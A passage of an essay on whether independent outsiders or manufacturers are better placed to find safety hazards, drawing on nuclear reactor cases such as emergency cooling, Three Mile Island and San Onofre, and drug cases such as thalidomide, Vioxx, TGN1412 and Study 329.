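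3. The reviewer finds out where the vendor's design figures and assumptions come from.
4. The reviewer enters those design figures into a different code, or asks the NRC's research office or a contractor to do it.
5. The reviewer runs a sample of the accidents that the vendor analysed, using realistic assumptions.
6. If the answers differ significantly, the NRC asks the vendor to explain, and the vendor's reply goes on the official record.
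7. The NRC bases its decision on what the vendor has put on that record, and never on its own calculation alone.

Realistic assumptions make the comparison more informative. Suppose the cladding must stay below 2,200°F, and the vendor's deliberately pessimistic calculation gives 2,050°F. The reviewer's realistic calculation should be well below that. If it gives 2,100°F, both results are still within the limit, but something is wrong with one of them, and the reviewer has a reason to ask the vendor about the difference.

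Doing the calculation also helps reviewers understand the design, which the guide lists as one of the calculation's purposes. A reviewer who has to enter every pipe and valve soon finds out which ones they do not understand. But the reviewer still works from the vendor's description of the plant, so although a separate code can expose faulty physics or arithmetic, an error in the vendor's drawings would affect both calculations.

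The NRC also relies on vendors to report their own mistakes. Under the rule in Federal Register (1988), a vendor or plant owner must report within thirty days if errors or changes in a code shift the predicted cladding temperature by more than 50°F in total, ignoring plus and minus signs. An error that raises the prediction by 40°F and another that lowers it by 30°F count as 70°F rather than the net 10°F, because large errors are evidence that nobody understands the code very well, even when they cancel out.

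Regulators wanted their own tools partly because they no longer believed some of the vendors' figures. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) recounts a debate that began in 1969 over how likely a reactor's automatic shutdown was to fail when needed. General Electric put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, thought it was about 1 in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". A manufacturing defect had already disabled all the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The AEC's consultants urged the agency to learn to build fault trees and accident models itself. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at a Westinghouse reactor at Salem, New Jersey, and the operators had to shut it down by hand.

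TRACE is now the NRC's main code for the behaviour of water and steam. Under agreements with the NRC, other countries receive the code, test it and report errors, which means many people with no reactor to sell have checked it. But it arrived late. In 2005, members of the NRC's advisory committee complained that a finished code would have been useful in several cases over the previous three years. For new types of fuel, the NRC also expects to base its codes on less data, which will make the results less certain.

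### Emergency cooling, and what the tests showed

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By 1970 it had allowed vendors to design emergency cooling systems mainly from simplified calculations. That November and December, researchers at its Idaho testing station ran four small experiments to check the calculation methods. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Walker (1992) records in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the NRC, that steam pressure held the coolant back and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

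The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 in a real reactor. The model also had only one loop of piping, while a power reactor has two to four, so the coolant had fewer ways in. One of the scientists said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core, but could not say how large the margin was.

Other researchers heated fuel cladding at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Industry experiments had suggested that it would swell by no more than 60 per cent in an accident, but the researchers found that it might swell by more than 100 per cent and obstruct the flow of water. Vendors claimed that the cladding would not fail below 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. The researchers did not need experience of designing reactors to learn this, because they could heat samples of cladding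 and measure what happened.

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria before its task force had finished. The criteria limited cladding temperature to 2,300°F and required vendors to assume that any emergency coolant injected while the vessel was still emptying would be lost.

Complete outsiders then joined the argument. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a report on the Idaho tests. Its members included Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account written soon after the events, Kendall later admitted that he had been unsure at the time of the basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

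Kendall and Ford learned by reading AEC reports, which were hard to find but not secret, and by visiting the people who had written them. By November 1971 Kendall had worked out from Oak Ridge's data that about 85 per cent of the fuel rods might swell enough to block most of the surrounding channel. The laboratory's associate director told the AEC that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

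The AEC opened public hearings in January 1972. Lawyers for the industry objected to Ford's questioning witnesses because he had never studied physics, but the board provisionally let him question them. He asked Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor development programme, about the source of a formula in the interim criteria. Shaw could not recall whether he had ever read it. Ford's ability to ask the question is a good example of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

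The AEC's own specialists supplied most of the damaging evidence. Robert Colmar, a regulatory official, testified that he had noticed weaknesses in the cooling systems in February 1970, while correcting Westinghouse's misinterpretation of its own computer programs. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, thought a 20 per cent change in one uncertain variable could make an acceptable system fail to prevent a meltdown. Hanauer, who chaired the task force, disagreed, but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood the area better. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. Kendall told the hearing that the experts knew enough but were "not heard".

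The commissioners announced their decision on 28 December 1973, and the rule took effect in 1974. It lowered the cladding temperature limit to 2,200°F and specified pessimistic assumptions for the calculations. All the reactor makers except General Electric had asked for criteria weaker than the interim ones. Kendall thought the changes were largely cosmetic, since nobody yet knew how a full-sized system would behave.

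By 1988, when the NRC revised the rule, research had shown that temperatures in an accident would be "much lower" than the required methods predicted. One of the last large experiments used the Upper Plenum Test Facility in Germany, a full-scale model of the vessel and piping of a four-loop reactor with a simulated core. Beckjord, the NRC's head of research, reported the results in a July 1990 memorandum in *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*. Late in the emptying of the vessel, when the 1974 rule assumed that all the injected coolant was lost, about 90 per cent of it was getting in. Most of the water injected near the break still escaped, but most of the water from the two pipes farthest away went down into the vessel. A Japanese rig with one twenty-first of the volume had shown no such difference between the pipes.

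The NRC's own code had also been wrong. In one full-scale test, 47 per cent of the coolant reached the bottom of the vessel, but the code had predicted 24 per cent. Programmers then improved the model until it gave about 47 per cent. The full-scale rig was imperfect too. A real vessel wall would release three to five times as much heat and hold back slightly more water, but real plants inject coolant faster, which has the opposite effect.

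The vendors were therefore right that their systems had a margin, but in 1971 no one, including the vendors, could show how large it was. Small tests had led the AEC and its critics to overestimate the danger. According to the NRC, the old rule restricted some reactors unnecessarily and raised the price of electricity. The revised rule lets owners use realistic calculations if they account for the uncertainty, but the NRC reported that most evaluations still used the older method in 2000.

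Outsiders had by then rebuilt the vendors' knowledge of emergency cooling and gone beyond it, but the work took nearly two decades and money from several governments. They also depended on the vendors for some of the evidence. Leyse (2018), a critic of the NRC, points out in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* that the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems. Ford told the 1972 hearings that those tests were the basic source of data on how a core cools as water returns to it.

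### The warnings before Three Mile Island

Large pipe breaks drew attention away from small leaks. A pressurised water reactor has a tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water, with a relief valve at the top. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole system was full. But if the relief valve sticks open, the system loses pressure and water elsewhere in it begins to boil. The steam pushes water into the pressurizer, so the level rises while the reactor is losing its coolant.

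This happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators saw the level rise and cut back the emergency pumps, without serious consequences. Two of the vendor's engineers understood the danger. Joseph Kelly circulated a memo on 1 November suggesting that the company give its customers guidance. In *A Little Background*, a strongly opinionated account, Devanney reports that the operator training department brushed Kelly off, and that one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, tried again on 9 February 1978. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), he described a "serious concern" that operators would stop the pumps too early, and explained why the pumps had to keep running.

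Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had reached the same conclusion from outside the company. The utility had ordered Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and he had been studying how they would behave with a very small leak. An NRC list of documents includes his 48-page draft from September 1977. The work required the layout of the vendor's reactor and a good understanding of boiling water, and as a customer's engineer he had both. *Three Mile instrument unreliable* (The Michigan Daily, 1979) quotes his January 1978 report, in which he warned that the pressurizer level was not a reliable guide to whether the core was being cooled, and that it might lead an operator to turn off the pumps. He sent the report to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978 and heard nothing for months.

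On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The water level in the pressurizer rose, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident found that both the reactor's vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event.

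The case partly supports both sides of the dispute. The vendor's engineers identified the hazard from an event in service, as the builders' argument would predict, and an outsider identified it by calculation at about the same time. Neither could make the vendor change the instructions. A regulator practising second-order oversight might have learned of Dunn's concern by talking to him.

The AEC had also commissioned an outside study, hiring Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor, to estimate the chances of a major accident using fault trees. Nearly 60 experts helped him. Critics found many faults in the study when it came out in 1975, and the NRC partly disowned it in early 1979. Wellock nevertheless credits it with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident at Three Mile Island.

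### The EPR's control systems

In November 2009 the nuclear regulators of Britain, France and Finland jointly objected to the EPR, a reactor already under construction in two of their countries. Its French designer, Areva, had given it one set of computers to run the plant in normal conditions and another to make it safe if something went wrong. The regulators found that the two sets exchanged signals in many complicated ways, so a fault in the control computers might also disable the safety computers meant to protect against it.

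This would be a common cause failure, like the limescale in the coffee machine. Even a weak connection between the control system and the safety system matters. In a hypothetical case, the control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and the two systems would fail together about once in 100,000 years if they were independent. If 1 in 100 control failures also disables the safety system, both fail together about once in 1,000 years.

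To see the problem, the regulators needed a map of which computers exchanged data, and the principle that a safeguard should not fail together with the system it backs up. They did not need to be able to write the software. They got the map from documents that the companies had to submit for a licence, but not easily. In December 2008 the head of the Finnish regulator had complained to Areva's chief executive that work on the control systems was making no real progress.

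The regulators required Areva to show that the systems would not fail together, without having shown that they would. Areva's engineers, who knew the systems best, had to find a solution. For the British design, Areva and the electricity company EDF restricted the signals that less important systems could send to the safety computers, and added a backup that did not use computers. The British regulator accepted the design in December 2012.

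### San Onofre's steam generators

A steam generator is a tall vessel in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water outside them. Southern California Edison, the owner of the San Onofre plant in California, ordered replacement steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The new design left out a central support and added 377 tubes. In January 2012, after about a year in service, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found that neighbouring tubes had been rubbing against one another, and eight tubes later failed pressure tests.

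Steam flowing fast enough past a bundle of tubes can make them shake harder and harder, because each tube's movement changes the flow around the next. Designers therefore calculate the ratio of the steam's speed to the speed at which this shaking begins, and keep it below 1. Mitsubishi calculated the steam speeds with its own code. NRC inspectors compared the results with those of ATHOS, a code developed by the American electricity industry's research institute, and found that Mitsubishi's code had underpredicted the speeds by a factor of three to four. For example, a calculated ratio of 0.3 would seem to leave ample margin, but if the true speed were 3.5 times higher, the ratio would be 1.05 and the tubes would shake.

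Unlike the EPR's critics, outsiders here needed numbers, which they could get by entering the generator's dimensions into an existing code. Nobody at the NRC had done this before the failure. The agency's rules let an owner make some changes to a plant without a licence amendment, and Edison had used them for the new design. In 2004 an Edison executive had written to Mitsubishi that design flaws could cause tube wear, which would be disastrous. His concern was justified, but Edison left the calculation to Mitsubishi.

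A second code alone might not have prevented the failure. Designers had provided supports mainly against vibration in one direction, but the San Onofre tubes vibrated in the other, which the industry had not seen in a working steam generator of this kind. Mitsubishi also concluded that the worse damaged unit had been made more precisely than its twin, so its supports pressed less firmly on the tubes and held them less well. The company had improved its manufacturing without knowing that the earlier irregularities helped keep the tubes still. Edison closed the plant permanently in June 2013.

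### Boron in the NuScale reactor

The American company NuScale designed a small reactor that cools itself without pumps in an accident. Its cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction shut down. During an emergency the core boils the water, the steam condenses on cold metal walls, and the water runs back down to the outside of the core. Almost all the boron stays behind when water boils, so the water collecting outside the core contains less and less of it.

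In a simplified version with invented numbers, the core and the space around it each hold 10 tonnes of water with 1,000 parts per million of boron. Each hour 1 tonne boils off the core and condenses outside, and 1 tonne flows back in. The water outside then loses a tenth of its boron per hour, and after *t* hours its concentration is:

1,000 × e^(−t/10)

That gives about 370 parts per million after ten hours and 90 after a day, while the core gains boron. The reactor stays shut down as long as the water mixes slowly. If a slug of the low-boron water rushed into the core, perhaps because operators were refilling the vessel, the chain reaction could start again.

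Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of specialists that the law requires to review reactor designs for the NRC, pressed this point in 2020, when the staff's review was nearly complete. They had NuScale's application and the staff's analysis, and they questioned both in meetings. The physics was familiar to anyone who had studied boiling reactors, but the members had to learn where steam would condense in NuScale's design and how the water would get back. NuScale changed the design, partly by adding holes that let water with more boron mix into the outer region. The committee supported certification but still wanted future applicants to examine what operators might do while recovering from an accident.

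An outsider discovered this in a new design that had no service record, before anyone had built the reactor. It also shows how a second group of outsiders can help, since the NRC's staff had already been reviewing the application for more than three years.

### Keeping the knowledge after the vendor leaves

A reactor may run for sixty years, and its vendor may not last that long. Combustion Engineering, which designed San Onofre's reactors, had changed owners twice by the time Edison ordered the new steam generators. Over the years, plant owners replace worn parts and alter procedures, and each change can undo something the original designers relied on. An owner may not notice the problem if the reasons for the design are known only to people who have retired.

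In 2003, a group of senior experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on safety recommended that every operator have a "design authority", a formally appointed group responsible for knowing the design and approving changes to it. The recommendation appears in the IAEA's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life*, usually known as INSAG-19. The operator can still buy detailed work from the vendor, but has to understand enough to judge it. It needs this knowledge for legal as well as practical reasons. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets*, the licensee, usually the operator, has prime responsibility for safety, and the IAEA's current requirements also call for such a group.

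Besides looking after drawings, the group in the World Nuclear Association's version obtains the design basis from whoever holds it and reviews the original assumptions whenever operating experience or research casts doubt on them. An operator that did this well would have had someone responsible for answering a letter like Michelson's.

INSAG-19 assumes that a vendor's knowledge can move to another organisation, given enough time and contact. Nuclear Engineering International points out that this may be hard for new or small operators, especially those that buy a finished plant under a single contract and take no part in designing it. These operators would receive the drawings but would not have heard the design debated.

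### Less review, under American reforms

American policy has recently moved towards less outside analysis. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also told the agency to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants. Those fees pay for much of the staff's time, so a cap could limit the hours reviewers can spend. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose the new rules and until November 2026 to complete them.

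Two of the order's provisions directly concern independent analysis. The order cut the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum and told the committee to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It also called for a faster approval route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested successfully. For those designs, the NRC is to consider only risks from the new use and not reopen questions the department has already dealt with.

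The NuScale hazard would probably have counted as novel, because the reactor cooled itself in a new way. The San Onofre hazard would have been harder to pick out, because the plant's steam generators were a familiar component from an experienced manufacturer and the owner had presented them as replacements. The pressurizer at Three Mile Island was familiar too. Reviewers have to know a design fairly well to recognise which of its ordinary parts has changed in a way that matters, and they get much of that knowledge from the detailed work that the order is meant to shorten.

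The faster route makes the Department of Energy's review more important. A successful test gives the NRC measurements that a calculation cannot, but a test reactor that runs for a few months will not reveal faults that take years to appear. The department is also responsible for promoting new reactors, as the AEC was when it interpreted the Idaho tests.

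## Medicines: hazards that knowledge of the design does not reveal

Engineers can calculate roughly how a reactor's cooling system will behave in an accident, and officials with their own computer code can repeat the calculation. Nobody can do this for a new medicine. A drug company knows what its product contains and how to make it, but the product acts on human bodies, which the company did not design and which differ from one another. Companies therefore test a drug on cells and animals, then on a few volunteers, and finally in clinical trials on hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom take a placebo or an existing drug for comparison.

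Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug gives 1 patient in 10,000 a serious illness each year. A one-year trial with 3,000 patients on the drug would produce 0.3 cases on average, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3), or about 74 per cent. Detecting such a harm reliably requires records from more patients, and a statistician with those records can analyse them without knowing how to make the drug.

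### The new stabiliser in Eprex

The case for manufacturer-run safety analysis is strongest for biological medicines, which are made in living cells. Most are large proteins, which are harder to describe completely than a small molecule such as aspirin, and patients may react differently if the manufacturer changes how it grows the cells, purifies the protein or packages it.

Johnson & Johnson's Eprex is a medicine of this kind. It is a version of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells, and doctors give it to patients whose failing kidneys make too little. Until 1998 the company stabilised it with albumin, a protein from human blood. According to Pharmaceutical Technology (2004), the European Union then told the company to stop using albumin, and the company replaced it with a detergent called polysorbate 80. The change was meant to make Eprex safer, because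 albumin might in theory pass on an infection.

Over the next few years a growing number of kidney patients on Eprex developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the marrow almost stops making red cells and the patient needs transfusions. Doctors had linked only three cases to drugs of this type in the previous decade. *Pure red-cell aplasia and antierythropoietin antibodies in patients treated with recombinant erythropoietin* (2002) describes 13 patients identified within three years. When the researchers added serum from these patients to healthy marrow in the laboratory, colonies of red cells failed to grow, and adding more of the drug reversed the effect. The antibodies that the patients had made against the drug also attacked their own erythropoietin.

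Johnson & Johnson assigned about 100 people to find the cause. They found nothing irregular in the manufacturing records, but an experimental test that separated the substances in a syringe showed several small, unexpected peaks. Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, traced these to the syringe's rubber stopper. The polysorbate had drawn compounds out of the rubber, and in mice these compounds strengthened the immune response to an unrelated protein. Some syringes already had coated stoppers, so the researchers could compare the forms of Eprex that patients had injected under the skin between 2001 and 2003.

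| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years of use | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 27,794 | 0.36 |
| Albumin, vial or syringe | 2 | 42,305 | 0.47 |

Patients using the coated stoppers had one case, whereas about 18 would have been expected at the rate for uncoated stoppers. The hazard seems to have come from the combination of polysorbate and uncoated rubber. The company had used rubber stoppers since 1994 without trouble, but nobody there knew that they were safe only with the old stabiliser.

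Doctors discovered the illness, and the company found the likely cause. An outsider could have run the same tests on a syringe from a pharmacy, but the company had the manufacturing records and could assign a hundred people to the investigation. Even so, it had not foreseen the illness when it changed the formula. A trial before the change would probably have missed it, because even at the higher rate, only 0.46 cases would be expected among 1,000 patients treated for a year.

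Johnson & Johnson's explanation may also be incomplete. The company paid for the study, which relied on cases that doctors chose to report. Better refrigeration and a European ban on injecting the drug under the skin of kidney patients, which began in December 2002, may have helped reduce the number of cases. The subtitle of Schellekens and Jiskoot's *Erythropoetin-associated PRCA* (2006) calls the illness "still an unresolved mystery". A trial of a competing version, described in *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa*, ended early after two patients developed antibodies. Investigators suspected tungsten, which can make the protein clump, from the pins that shape the glass syringes. Years after the company had coated the stoppers, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority reported nine new cases among Eprex users, eight of them confirmed, in *Increase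 in antibody-mediated Pure Red Cell Aplasia (PRCA) cases* (2013). It added that scientists only partly understood the mechanism.

Johnson & Johnson concluded that regulators should require new clinical trials whenever a manufacturer uses a new process to make a biological medicine, even a familiar one. This is a reasonable lesson from Eprex, but the requirement would also have made it more expensive for competitors to bring out copies of the company's drugs.

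### Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American firm William S. Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that the German company Chemie Grünenthal had sold since 1957. Doctors in several countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. By law Merrell could start selling the drug after sixty days unless the agency objected.

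Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the evidence of safety too thin, and she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. The company sent more material and complained to her superiors, but she kept asking for better evidence. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed numb and tingling hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell to investigate and to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. While working on malaria drugs during the war, she had learned that a rabbit foetus could not break down quinine as its mother could.

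That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that mothers of babies born with missing or shortened limbs had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug within days, and Merrell dropped its application in March 1962. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States, where Merrell had given the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients.

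Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than Merrell and Grünenthal did, but she knew enough pharmacology to see which questions the companies had not answered, and she had the legal power to hold up the sale until they answered them. The delay gave Lenz time to discover, from patients, that the drug caused birth defects. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it, so a reviewer no longer had to object within sixty days to stop a sale.

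### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, blocks an enzyme involved in inflammation while mostly sparing a related one that protects the stomach. To show that it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR on 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, for a median of nine months. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

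Merck's preferred explanation was that naproxen had protected its users. This was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or the other drug was causing them. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80 per cent, whereas aspirin prevents about a quarter of first heart attacks. With only 24 heart attacks in the trial, chance could have exaggerated the gap, but even if the true gap was at the low end of the usual margin of error, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40 per cent.

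Outsiders had reasons to suspect Vioxx. In research partly funded by Merck, Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had found that drugs of this type suppress a substance that helps prevent blood clots. In 2001 cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic compared heart attack rates in VIGOR with those of people taking placebos in other trials, and called for further research. The comparison was weak because the other trials had recruited different kinds of patients. By then the FDA's reviewers had data on all 20 heart attacks, but the published VIGOR article had left out three. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* complained that two authors who worked for Merck had known about the three well before publication.

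The FDA added a warning to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale. Evidence that Vioxx itself raised the risk came from APPROVe, a trial that Merck had designed to find out whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo, and the trial was due to last three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo, or about one extra case for every 140 patients treated for a year. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison was with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

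Merck said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. In 2006 it acknowledged that it had misdescribed the statistical test behind this claim, and the test it had named gave much weaker support. Swiss researchers had meanwhile pooled the earlier trials and found that patients on Vioxx had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups by the end of 2000. A company had run or paid for all the pooled trials, so the researchers relied on Merck's work but interpreted the results independently.

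### A hair dryer and TGN1412

On 13 March 2006 six healthy men in London took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody switched on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount macaque monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes the men were in agony from a "cytokine storm", a surge of the chemicals immune cells use as signals, and within 12 hours all six were in intensive care. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes. *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, published in The Scientist, quotes a statement in which TeGenero called the effects "unpredicted".

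British regulators sent the remaining drug to a public laboratory, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC). *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release* (Stebbings, 2015) reports that the laboratory found no contamination and no error in the formulation. Standard tests on human cells produced no inflammatory reaction, and macaques showed no harm at doses from 0.1 to 50 milligrams per kilogram. The outside laboratory had repeated the usual tests and, like TeGenero, found no sign of danger.

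NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on* calls the next finding serendipitous. The scientists used a hair dryer to dry the antibody onto the wells of a plastic plate before adding human blood cells, and the cells responded more strongly than to the most potent stimulant in the laboratory. In the standard test the antibody had floated freely in liquid, but in the body other cells probably hold it in place, much as the plastic did.

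Monkey cells did not react strongly even on the coated plates. *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues, 2010) attributes this to a class of T cell that carries the antibody's target in humans but not in macaques. NIBSC concluded that monkey tests could never have predicted the reaction. But a review, *TGN1412*, argues that the monkeys' low-level release of cytokines should have made TeGenero more cautious, and that the company had done too few tests on human cells.

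NIBSC's scientists had an advantage over TeGenero because they knew the drug was dangerous and could keep changing the test until it showed why. They might well have passed the drug if they had received it in 2005, so the episode gives little support to the idea that a government laboratory would have caught the hazard in advance. The doctors could have limited the harm without understanding T cells. They dosed the six men minutes apart, and if they had waited a day after the first, the other five would probably have escaped harm.

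The outsiders' discovery did become part of routine testing. *Perspective of using in vitro models to understand immunotherapy-induced cytokine release syndrome* reports that the FDA now suggests using tests developed after the trial on a wider range of drugs that act on the immune system.

### Recoding Study 329

Interpreting a trial also takes judgement about how to describe what happened to each patient. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran Study 329 to test whether its antidepressant paroxetine worked in adolescents. For eight weeks, 275 patients took paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo. The article published in 2001 presented paroxetine as effective and safe. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote every draft of the article, with limited input from the doctors named on it. New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline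 for fraud in 2004 over its reporting of the drug's trials in children.

In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis of the company's data. Scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with the older drug and 9.1 with the placebo. The difference between paroxetine and the placebo was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also checked how the company had described side effects. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they had the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34 per cent of the participants. They judged that some events filed under a term for unstable moods should have counted as suicidality. Readers of the finished tables could not have seen this, because the tables contained only the milder term. The researchers concluded that the study had not shown that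 paroxetine was effective or safe in adolescents.

Deciding whether a doctor's note describes moodiness or suicidal behaviour takes clinical experience, which is as common outside drug companies as inside them. The researchers could have been biased in the other direction, and they saw only about a third of the forms. But they published their method and data, so anyone who suspects bias can check for it.

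### Two alarms that were partly wrong

The New York lawsuit led GlaxoSmithKline to put its trial results online. In 2007 two outsiders, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski, drew on those results to pool 42 trials of another of the company's drugs, rosiglitazone, which treats diabetes. Many of the trials were unpublished, and together they covered about 27,800 patients. Nissen and Wolski found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent, with a margin of error from 3 to 98 per cent. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that in July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk to the heart.

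Heart attacks were rare in these trials, most of which were not designed to study the heart. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later collection of 54 rosiglitazone trials, which counted a broader range of serious heart problems and strokes. In 15 of them no patient had such an event, and in another 21 all the events occurred in one group of patients. A trial with no events gives no ratio between the groups, and one with events in only one group gives a ratio of zero or infinity, so analysts have to choose a rule for handling such trials. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that when other researchers applied different rules to the 2007 data, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant. All the pooled analyses still leaned towards harm.

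GlaxoSmithKline was also running a trial, RECORD, which European regulators had asked for in 2000. It compared rosiglitazone with standard treatment in 4,447 patients over an average of five and a half years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the rate of hospitalisation or death from heart problems among patients on rosiglitazone was 0.99 times the rate among the others. An FDA reviewer who went through the case records in 2010 thought the company had missed or misjudged some events in a way that favoured the drug. European regulators had rosiglitazone taken off the market that year, and the FDA severely restricted its use.

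The FDA then asked for an independent review of RECORD's data by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the review confirmed the company's original findings, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. Nissen and Wolski's estimate was now much less convincing, but RECORD had not disproved it. For heart attacks alone, RECORD's estimate was an increase of 14 per cent, with a margin of error from a 20 per cent reduction to a 63 per cent increase, which includes Nissen and Wolski's figure of 43 per cent.

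The alarm over ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac, began with a laboratory mistake. In September 2019 the American online pharmacy Valisure petitioned the FDA to recall the drug, reporting more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable cause of cancer, in a single tablet. The FDA's limit was 96 nanograms a day. Valisure's test heated the samples to 130°C, and ranitidine forms NDMA when heated, so the test created much of the NDMA it measured. *Risk of Cancer Following the Use of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Contaminated Ranitidine Products* gives the highest level in later tests as nine times the limit. That is about 860 nanograms, roughly 1/3,500 of Valisure's figure.

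Valisure had also suggested that ranitidine turned into NDMA inside the body. FDA researchers Gao, Karfunkle and colleagues (2021) put tablets in simulated stomach fluid with nitrite, which the reaction needs (*In Vitro Analysis of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Formation From Ranitidine*). No NDMA formed, even at 50 times the highest normal level of nitrite. The FDA also ran a clinical study, described in *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, and found no extra NDMA in the blood or urine of people who had taken the drug.

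Someone who knew ranitidine's chemistry well would probably have tested it at a lower temperature, which is a fair point in favor of manufacturer-run analysis. But the tablets did contain too much NDMA, and *Determination of N-nitrosodimethylamine in Ranitidine Dosage Forms by ESI-LC-MS/MS* notes that the amount rose during storage. Valisure was wrong about the quantity, and probably wrong that NDMA forms in the stomach, but it was right that patients should not be taking the tablets. Ranitidine left the American market in April 2020.

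### Who pays and what the trials report

A sceptic could say that critics picked Vioxx and Study 329 because they are notorious. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, has repeatedly carried out a broader test by comparing large numbers of trials according to who paid for them. Its 2017 review drew on 75 studies, which, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

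The evidence on side effects is less clear. An earlier edition covering 48 studies, summarised in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, concluded that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. By 2017 the estimate was too imprecise to show a difference.

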